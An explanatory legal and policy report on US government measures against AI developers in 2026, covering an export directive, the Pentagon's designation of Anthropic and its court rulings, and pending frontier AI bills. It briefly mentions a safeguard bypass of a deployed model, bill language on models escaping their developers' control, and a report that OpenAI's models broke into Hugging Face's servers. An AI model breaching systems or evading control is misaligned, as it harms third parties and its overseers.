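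The consultations with developers probably did not trigger the Federal Advisory Committee Act. In *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton* (1993), a federal appeals court distinguished a committee that advises as a group from people who each give their own views. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google seem to have commented separately on the draft, and the August meeting was mainly a briefing.

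The act could become relevant if the same companies met regularly and agreed on joint recommendations. Such a group might form, since a White House official told Axios in September that officials were still working with industry on carrying out the framework. Gold Eagle also brings companies and officials together, but it coordinates software repairs, and the act covers advice. Even a committee covered by the act may close a meeting to discuss classified information or confidential business matters, and documents exempt under the Freedom of Information Act can still be withheld.

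### Whether the framework is licensing in practice

Critics from both parties call the result a licensing system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime." Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress writes that the framework, the export controls on Anthropic and the limits on GPT-5.6 did not individually create such a regime, but that "together they amount to one."

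A license normally means that the law forbids an activity until an official permits it. The framework is not licensing in that sense, because a developer can legally release a model inside the United States without submitting it. The framework also does not cover anyone who publishes a model's weights, which would be a strange exception in a licensing system.

Conner's argument depends on what happens to a developer that refuses review, and the evidence differs by company. It is strongest for Anthropic, which can hardly regard the framework as optional. Lutnick could restore the export controls if Anthropic broke its June promises to cooperate on future releases, so the company would risk losing foreign customers if it withheld its next major model from review.

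OpenAI has made no such public commitment, but it has seen what happened to its rival and has already accepted limits it disliked. A source told Axios that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces," which could mean avoiding punishment or keeping a valuable customer happy. No developer is known to have refused a review under the framework, so nobody outside the government knows how officials would respond to a refusal.

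Smaller companies with less advanced models face little pressure of this kind for now. Ropes & Gray expects that pressure to grow, because voluntary programs that most of an industry joins tend to become the standard for judging companies. For example, after a serious cyberattack, a developer might have to explain to a jury why it skipped the review.

The "de facto licensing" label is fair for Anthropic's closed models, probably fair for OpenAI's, and an exaggeration for the industry as a whole. It is most accurate for the trusted partner stage, because the government's records reportedly describe the government clearing customers. It is less accurate for general release, because the White House denies giving permission and the order gives officials no veto.

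A company that applies for an ordinary export license gets a timetable, written reasons if BIS intends to refuse, and a right to appeal. The framework's reported terms give developers none of these. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to consider giving presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

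## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and what a court required

The fullest court ruling on how the executive branch may treat an AI developer comes from a dispute over a military contract. In February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled in August that both men's actions were unconstitutional. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation that Hegseth had made under another statute. Neither case concerns export law, but both depend on what officials owe a company before they act against it for national security reasons, which a court would also have to consider in reviewing the June 12 directive.

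### The contract dispute and the orders of February 27

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon demanded in fall 2025 that the company accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

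On February 24, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

In a social media post the next afternoon, Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately and called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs." About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal," ordered the designation, and announced that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he made the designation formal under two procurement statutes. Congress assigned challenges under the two statutes to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington.

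| Action | What it did | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, February 27 | Told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Lin barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | Told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic | Lin set it aside |
| Designation under section 3252 of Title 10 | Excluded Anthropic from work on national security systems | Lin set it aside |
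| Designation under section 4713 of Title 41 | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

### The evidence behind the designation

The government had to give Lin its administrative record, the file on which officials based their decision. The whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract with Amodei. Michael finished the memo on March 2, one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation it was meant to justify. The earlier records did not mention a supply chain risk. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

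Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, but he cited no technical means of doing so. Anthropic said in sworn statements, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's systems. It can only offer a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using.

The government then changed its argument. Michael's first declaration to the court, on March 17, warned that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, he wrote only about the danger of a tampered update. By summer, the government's lawyers agreed that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. They argued instead that officials could not trust Anthropic not to tamper with future models, because it had questioned the military's use of Claude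 and quarreled with the Pentagon in the press.

Michael's own conduct weakened this argument. On March 4, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What Lin decided

Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26 with a preliminary injunction, an order that preserves the existing situation while a case continues. In the accompanying opinion, *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she rejected the "Orwellian notion" that an American company becomes a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government. On August 27, after the record was complete, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything.

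Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering covert acts such as planting malicious code, and a company that openly insists on its contract terms is not acting covertly. Hegseth also skipped steps that Congress and the Pentagon's own rules required. He declared that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, not from Michael. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

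These failures also violated the Administrative Procedure Act, as did the stated reasons, which Lin found implausible and probably a pretext.

For its First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Hegseth and Trump had supplied much of the proof in their posts. The burden then shifted to the government to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. The government argued that the refusal alone had created the risk. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic had kept the same restrictions for two years while officials praised its work. When she asked the government's lawyer whether officials could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, the lawyer would not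 answer yes or no.

Lin's due process holding is the most useful one for other developers. She found that officials had given Anthropic no meaningful notice or chance to object before they acted. The company knew the Pentagon disliked its terms but learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. A short exchange beforehand could have cleared up Michael's mistake about remote access.

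The Commerce Department was one of the defendants. Several of its offices had removed Anthropic's products in early March, and Lin held it and most of the other agencies liable on the speech and due process claims. The department won on a narrower claim about unauthorized sanctions because it had taken only interim steps. The government also defeated Anthropic's argument that Trump had violated the separation of powers.

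Lin set aside the designation and issued a separate order of final relief (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026). She refused to delay her permanent injunction by even a week, but she did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. As under her March order (Lin, 2026), the Pentagon could move to other suppliers as long as it did so lawfully.

### The government's case and the ruling in Washington

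The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A military that builds a model into its operations has reason to worry that the supplier may later object to how it is used. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that the concern remained even if nobody believed there was a remote kill switch, because the model itself was unpredictable. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government, accepts that courts should review national security decisions but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that such a supplier creates.

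These are good reasons to buy from someone else, but much less convincing reasons to stop a contractor from using Claude in non-military work. By the end, the government was no longer defending that restriction.

The Washington case concerned only section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. That law normally gives a company notice and 30 days to respond, but lets an agency act first in urgent national security cases. In April, the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war. But they called the meaning of urgency one of the case's "novel and difficult questions," according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon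 to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk covered by the statute, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also found that Hegseth had acted within constitutional limits. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

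This did not overturn Lin's judgment, which rests on another statute and also covers the President's order and the contractor boycott. But it leaves Anthropic shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain despite winning in San Francisco. The two courts took nearly opposite views of many of the same events, partly because the 2018 law has its own definition of the risk and exception for urgency, and partly because they disagreed about how far judges should trust officials who say a supplier is dangerous.

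Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. The court had not ruled on the petition by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

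The government appealed the March injunction in the San Francisco case to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the appeal at both sides' request until the Washington court ruled. After the August judgment, Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight that ruling too.

### The general test for due process

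The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and companies can invoke it too. A court first asks whether the government has taken something the clause protects. Property includes contracts and land. Liberty is broader and can include a good reputation if the government damages it while also removing a legal right, which lawyers call "stigma plus." In a 1971 Wisconsin case, officials had posted a woman's name in liquor stores as an excessive drinker, which made it illegal to sell her alcohol. The Supreme Court held that she should have had a hearing first.

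If the interest is protected, the court decides how much process the person should have received. The Supreme Court set out the method in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the case of a Virginia man whose disability benefits the government had stopped without a hearing. Judges weigh:

- the importance of the private interest;
- the risk that the procedure used will produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
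- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of the extra safeguard.

Eldridge lost. Officials had based their decision mostly on written medical reports, which he could answer in writing, and he would get back pay if he won a later hearing. So due process does not always require a hearing before the government acts. Whether it does depends heavily on how easily the government can repair a mistake.

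Applying this test to the designation, Lin found that Anthropic had a protected interest because the government had both publicly branded it an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work. Lin also found that the risk of error was high, since an explanation from the company would have corrected the central claim, and that the government had not shown any urgency that would justify acting before hearing from Anthropic.

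### *Ralls v. CFIUS*

The leading case on what the government must give a company in a national security matter is *Ralls v. CFIUS*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2014. Ralls was an American company owned by two Chinese citizens. In 2012 it bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near airspace that the Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop work, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects.

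Ralls had met with officials and given a presentation, but nobody had shown it the evidence, so it had to guess at their concerns and could not answer them. The court held that before losing its property, the company should have had notice of the official action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it, and a chance to rebut that evidence. The government did not have to disclose classified evidence.

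Two of the government's failed arguments are relevant to export controls. The first was that the statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision. The judges read the bar as protecting his judgment about security, not the procedure by which he reached it, so they heard the due process claim. The government also argued that Ralls had accepted the risk by buying the projects without asking CFIUS first. The court rejected this because Ralls still owned the projects under state law.

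Judge Henderson, who dissented in Anthropic's case 12 years later, wrote the *Ralls* opinion.

In August 2026, the same court applied these principles to Hesai, a Chinese laser-sensor maker that the Pentagon had put on a public list of Chinese military companies. It held that, without a specific showing of urgency, the Pentagon should have notified Hesai, disclosed its unclassified material and let the company respond in writing. Lin relied heavily on that decision nine days later.

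### The June 12 directive: what Anthropic lost

To use these cases against the June 12 directive, Anthropic would first need a protected interest. The reputation argument that won in San Francisco is weaker here because Lutnick's letter was private, and he wrote that foreign spies might obtain the models, not that Anthropic was an adversary. Anthropic could easily show the "plus", since the letter changed its legal position, but it would have a harder time showing stigma.

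The better argument is based on property. Anthropic had contracts with foreign customers, and for 18 days it could not perform them without a license. Lin's opinion does not support this argument, because she did not need to decide whether the company's existing contracts were protected. There is some support in *Ralls*, which shows that property can be protected even when its owner knew that the government might step in.

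The department would cite *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea in which the Supreme Court said that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. The case is a serious obstacle to any claim about future sales abroad, but a weaker answer to a claim about contracts that Anthropic had lawfully signed and was already performing when the letter arrived. A court could plausibly rule either way, and many judges would assume a protected interest and proceed to the balancing test.

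The loss was large but brief. Unlike Eldridge, Anthropic could not expect to be repaid for lost sales if the directive turned out to be a mistake.

### The risk of a mistake and the cost of asking

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about a fact they could have tested. The company said weaker models, including a competitor's, could find the same software flaws as Fable 5 with its safeguards bypassed. If so, taking Fable 5 offline protected nobody from that technique. A written statement of the government's concern would have let Anthropic send its test results before the letter went out.

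The Commerce Department could argue that Anthropic had already seen Amazon's findings and had spent hours talking to officials, which is more than the company got from the Pentagon. But Ralls had also talked to officials, and the court found that talks were not enough when a company did not know what it had to rebut. If officials never identified their specific concern, as Anthropic says, the June 12 conversations did little to reduce the risk of error.

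A fuller hearing would have taken days, but officials had time to send a one-page summary of their reasons. More than four hours passed between the government's ultimatum and the letter, so they could have asked for a reply by late afternoon without delaying the directive.

### Urgency and notice after the fact

The Commerce Department's best argument is urgency, and its case for urgency was stronger than the Pentagon's. A vast number of people were already using Fable 5, and some of them might have been learning to get around its safeguards. The department acted the day after Amazon's warning. Hegseth, by contrast, called Anthropic a security risk while requiring it to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

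The usual example of real urgency is freezing a terrorist group's bank accounts, where a warning would let the group move its money. A warning to Anthropic could have stayed secret from users, so it would not have had that kind of effect. The only danger was that the model would remain available during the delay. Judges might still accept that a few hours mattered, especially in Washington, where the appeals court has just upheld an immediate exclusion on grounds of urgency.

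The argument is stronger for one model than the other. Only selected partners could use Mythos 5. Officials had been considering export controls for weeks because of who those partners were, so they had time to write to Anthropic about that concern.

Even in a real emergency, the government may only delay an explanation and a hearing, not deny them. Once the models were offline, the danger had passed, and so had most of the reason for withholding an explanation. The department could point to its meetings with Anthropic, which began within days and ended with the withdrawal of the controls. A judge might well find that these talks gave the company most of what a hearing would have. But officials had no duty to hold them, and Anthropic was bargaining with people who could keep its product offline for as long as they liked. The public does not know whether Anthropic ever received a written account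 of the evidence.

The formal alternative was to apply for a license. The applicant would have received written reasons for a denial, but only after a review that can take months. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic told the court on June 4 that it had received the government's decision on reconsideration, three months after the designation. A remedy this slow is of little use for a model that competitors may overtake within that time.

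### Classified evidence

Commerce may have had classified intelligence about who was using the models, which *Ralls* would let it withhold. It would still have to disclose unclassified evidence, such as its testers' results, and Lutnick's letter contained hardly any facts of either kind. In the Pentagon case, the government never claimed that secrecy had prevented it from giving notice, and it later filed its entire record publicly.

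Because Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance, officials could also have briefed a few cleared employees, if the agencies that owned the intelligence agreed. The Constitution probably does not require such a briefing, but the option makes it harder to argue that no explanation was possible.

### How far the comparison goes

Courts give the Pentagon more freedom when it spends its own money on a supplier than when it regulates other people's business. Lin treated the orders against Anthropic as regulation because they covered private companies' dealings with one another. An export directive is regulation by nature, so on that point Anthropic would have a better case against Commerce than it had against the Pentagon.

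Most of the other differences favor Commerce. Congress largely exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, so Lin's rulings about missing steps and implausible reasons would not directly apply. Anthropic could still bring constitutional claims, and Lin noted that judges hearing such claims can look beyond an agency's own file. But a retaliation claim would be difficult. No official is known to have written about the June directive the way Trump and Hegseth wrote in February, and the White House has denied any connection between the two disputes. The directive was also temporary, and it followed a specific technical warning from another company.

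Lin's opinion does not bind other judges. Legion LegalTech sued over the directive in Washington, where a judge must follow *Ralls* and *Hesai* but also the September ruling for the Pentagon. Those decisions make urgency the likely deciding issue. Under them, Anthropic's claim that it deserved a hearing before Fable 5 went offline looks weak, but its claim to a prompt written explanation afterward looks fairly strong.

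A successful challenge to Commerce's license requirement might not have restored access to the models. In *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit found only procedural errors, sent the matter back to the Pentagon, and left the company on the list in the meantime. Lin gave Anthropic more relief because she had also found that the designation violated the statute. A court that faulted only Commerce's procedure could have left the requirement in place while officials wrote out their reasons.

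Customers are in a worse position than developers. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents of a nursing home had no right to a hearing before the government cut off the home's funding, because the government had acted against the home and harmed the residents only indirectly. Legion's loss of Fable 5 was similarly indirect.

A company that agrees to a government request has trouble challenging it on procedural grounds. OpenAI was legally free to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in June, so the government formally took nothing from it. OpenAI would have to prove that officials had coerced it before it could complain about the lack of notice or reasons. Officials who want to avoid a hearing therefore have some incentive to ask a developer for a delay rather than order one.

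## Bills that would give the Commerce Department power over AI models

Congress could settle many of these disputes by writing a procedure into law. By December 4, 2026, its members had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, but Congress had passed none of them. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly on whether developers need permission before releasing a model and who tests it. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would give officials less power.

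| Proposal | When the government could stop a model | Who decides | Who tests | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | When it poses an imminent catastrophic risk (July version) | Secretary of Commerce | Private verifiers | July version bars new state rules on the same subjects; November version keeps stronger state laws |
| MONITOR Act | Before release, until it has approval | Regulator in Commerce | Private verifiers | Keeps stronger state laws |
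| SAFE AI Act draft | Before release if it seems unacceptably dangerous, or in an emergency | Secretary of Commerce | Government staff inside the company | Keeps stronger state laws |
| Anthropic's draft | When it poses an imminent risk of mass casualties or huge damage | A court, at the government's request | Private evaluators | Overrides some state laws |

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

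The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June 2026. The draft was 269 pages long, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong. Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its provisions on frontier models as a separate bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, lists three sponsors from each party.

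The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the Biden administration's reporting proposal. The larger a developer is, the more it would have to do, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks by the time it deployed the model, and tell the department about serious safety incidents.
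- Large developers, with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly outside audit.
- Very large developers, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending, would also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the department licenses. The IVO could see the company's unredacted records at any time.

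The bill's text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) counts spending on fine-tuning, security and evaluation as well as training, regardless of how the company accounts for it, which makes the spending test hard to evade. The revenue test is a bigger weakness, because a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would escape the audits and the IVO no matter how advanced its model was. Under the bill's summary, officials could raise the thresholds, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If better methods let someone train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress might have to amend the law to cover it.

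### How the July bill would block a model

Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." The harm must be at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute materially to that harm by providing help, not otherwise publicly available, with a cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct like theft or murder, without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

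The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. It would expire after 45 days, and the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued, unless the danger was too imminent. A final order would require the full written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it by making a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met those conditions or the risk passed.

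A developer could ask for an expedited hearing inside the department, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to the federal district court in Washington and then to the D.C. Circuit. The summary does not specify a number of days for the hearing or a standard of proof. Agencies usually decide such cases by whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, but the Secretary would have to prove only that a serious risk existed, which is easier than proving that a disaster was likely.

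Congress would receive every order and a twice-yearly report on the use of the power. The summary mentions no requirement to publish the orders, so the public might first hear of one from the developer. Penalties could reach $10 million per violation per day, and willfully violating an order would be a crime.

### June 2026 under the July bill

Amazon's chief executive warned the Treasury Secretary about Fable 5 on June 11. If the July bill and its regulations had been in force then, Anthropic would almost certainly have counted as a very large developer, so its IVO could have examined Amazon's findings right away. If the IVO had decided that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have had 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, though he could apparently have acted without a referral.

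Lutnick could therefore have stopped both models on June 12, but only for a different reason. The danger that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models would not have been enough by itself, because espionage need not kill anyone or damage property. He would have had to connect the bypass to something like an attack on a power grid. Anthropic would have had a strong reply to any claim that the models gave help "not otherwise publicly available", because GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, could find the same software flaws.

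Officials' broader fear was that someone would soon find a bypass that unlocked all of Mythos's hacking skills. That risk fits the definition better, because those skills could plausibly cause $1 billion in damage. But the bill requires a "present or impending" risk, and it would have been hard to show that a bypass nobody had found yet was impending. The suspicion that a group linked to China was already using Amazon's bypass would have helped officials meet this requirement, if they had evidence for it.

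| Date | What happened in 2026 | What the July bill would have required or allowed |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Lutnick's letter imposed a license requirement with no end date | A provisional order with reasons and conditions for lifting it |
| June 30 | Lutnick withdrew the requirement | The same, if Anthropic had met the conditions |
| July 27 | | The provisional order would have expired |
| October 25 | | A final order issued on July 27 would have expired |

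The time limits would not have brought the models back any sooner, because the actual controls lasted only 18 days. Requiring the order to state the conditions for lifting it would probably have made more difference. If Lutnick had needed to include the reported demand for unbreakable safeguards, Anthropic could have told a hearing officer on the first day that the demand was impossible to meet.

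The order could also have been better tailored to the problem. The Secretary would not have had to show that Anthropic was exporting anything or require the company to sort users by nationality. For example, he could have suspended Fable 5 while leaving Mythos 5 available to its selected partners. He could also have cut off every American user, which the June letter did not formally do.

Customers would have gained much less. The summary mentions a hearing only for the developer, so Legion LegalTech would still have had to hope that Anthropic contested the order.

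### What the July bill would leave alone

The July bill makes section 8 the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to stop officials from using a looser power for the same purpose, but BIS might still use one by citing a different reason. Lutnick based his June letter on diversion to foreign spies, which he could argue is separate from catastrophic risk. A judge would then have to decide whether the stated reason was the real one, possibly without seeing the department's file.

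The clause would not prevent informal requests either, because a request is not a legal restriction. Officials could still have asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. But OpenAI could have refused more easily, because the model was below the company's critical threshold for hacking in OpenAI's own tests and the Secretary would have struggled to justify an emergency order.

### State law and Trahan's revision

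The sponsors' hardest problem has been what to do about state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something* (July 2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed that part in the July bill. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and the bill's summary lists California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate how people use AI. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* presents the narrower clause as an answer to the earlier criticism. The *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's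 office said the June draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, but the summary of the July bill includes no such protection.

Trahan announced another update to the bill on November 19 and promised the full text later (Targeted News Service, *Trahan Releases Updated FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section*, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the new version leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards. They describe it as the least prescriptive of the three bills.

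Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the July sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Without the override, the bill no longer provides that uniformity, which may be why Obernolte has not joined.

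### The SAFE AI Act

On the same day as Trahan's announcement, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The sponsors promised safety frameworks, incident reports, "strong government oversight and due process," civil penalties, and an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer said they were still seeking comments from experts. The fuller discussion draft of the bill appeared about two weeks after the outline.

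The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face, for example, might have had a direct claim against OpenAI after OpenAI's models broke into its servers in July.

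This bill would make CAISI a regulator that could require a developer to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No other federal power in these cases goes that far. Even BIS's June letter restricted only who could use finished models and left Anthropic free to build new ones.

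The main difficulty is that the Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, while most of the bill would take effect 18 months later. If Congress had passed it on January 1, 2025, those parts would have started on July 1, 2026, the day Anthropic restored Fable 5. During the June dispute, Lutnick would have had the power to halt a model without most of the rules that should guide its use. Whether he would have owed Anthropic a prompt hearing would depend on how the sponsors wrote their promise of due process into the bill.

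If the whole law had been in effect, government evaluators would have tested Fable 5 and its safeguards before June 9, and Lutnick would have had to decide then whether to block it. The evaluators might still have missed Amazon's bypass, as American and British testers evidently did in voluntary tests. But Anthropic and the government would at least have had the same test results to argue over.

### The MONITOR Act

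Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff called its requirements "commonsense regulations." Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as a full licensing regime that would formalize what the Trump administration already does, but the White House denies that developers currently need its permission.

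Private verifiers would do the testing. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them.

If the MONITOR Act had been in force in June 2026, the dispute over Fable 5 would have happened before the launch. Anthropic would have needed a formal decision from the regulator, which would have settled whether officials approved the release. If the regulator had refused, nobody would have built Fable 5 into a product and then lost access to it three days later.

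However, Amazon reported the bypass after the launch, when an approval might already have been in force. The outcome would then have depended on how the government could withdraw its approval and what it owed the developer before doing so. If officials could have revoked the license without notice, as they can an export license, Anthropic would have been about as exposed as it was on June 12.

The burden of such a system also depends heavily on its deadlines, and Hashim and colleagues' comparison lists none for MONITOR. If Anthropic had applied on June 9 and waited the 90 days that export licenses can take, it would have received an answer on September 7. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September 9. A 30-day review would have ended on July 9, the day GPT-5.6 became publicly available.

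### Shutdown power in another department

On the same day that Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down," according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The bill would give the power to order a shutdown to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the federal cybersecurity agency.

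Anthropic could already shut down its models in June, when it took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within about five hours of Lutnick's letter. A requirement that developers be able to throttle a model might have been more useful, because Anthropic could have slowed or limited risky uses without cutting off other users. Homeland Security would also have had to make its own case for a shutdown, which might have separated the hacking risk from Commerce's export concerns.

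The two July bills conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make a Commerce order the only federal means of restricting a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but the other bill would let Homeland Security issue shutdown orders, which would often serve the same purpose. Congress could not sensibly pass both without deciding which department takes precedence.

An older proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would put a testing program in the Energy Department. Its sponsors, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wanted the tests to give Congress evidence for future regulation. The department's laboratories have long handled nuclear secrets, which would make classified testing easier. CAISI's advantage is that it has worked with the developers since 2024.

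### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had called for a statutory process on the night its models went offline, and by October it was showing lawmakers a draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the draft, which Politico obtained. A spokesperson said the draft followed a policy framework that Anthropic had been promoting since June.

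The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. These limits resemble the FRONTIER Act's but leave out chemical and nuclear weapons.

Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The government would then have to prove its case in court before stopping the model.

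If an evaluator had confirmed Amazon's finding on Friday, June 12, the department might not have received the report until Monday, June 15. Officials could have gone to a judge sooner if they already had the evidence, but Fable 5 would have stayed online while the judge decided. Anthropic would have made the same point about GPT-5.5, and the government would probably have lost if Amazon's bypass was its only evidence. That might have been the right result for this bypass, but a dangerous one if officials were right about the next bypass.

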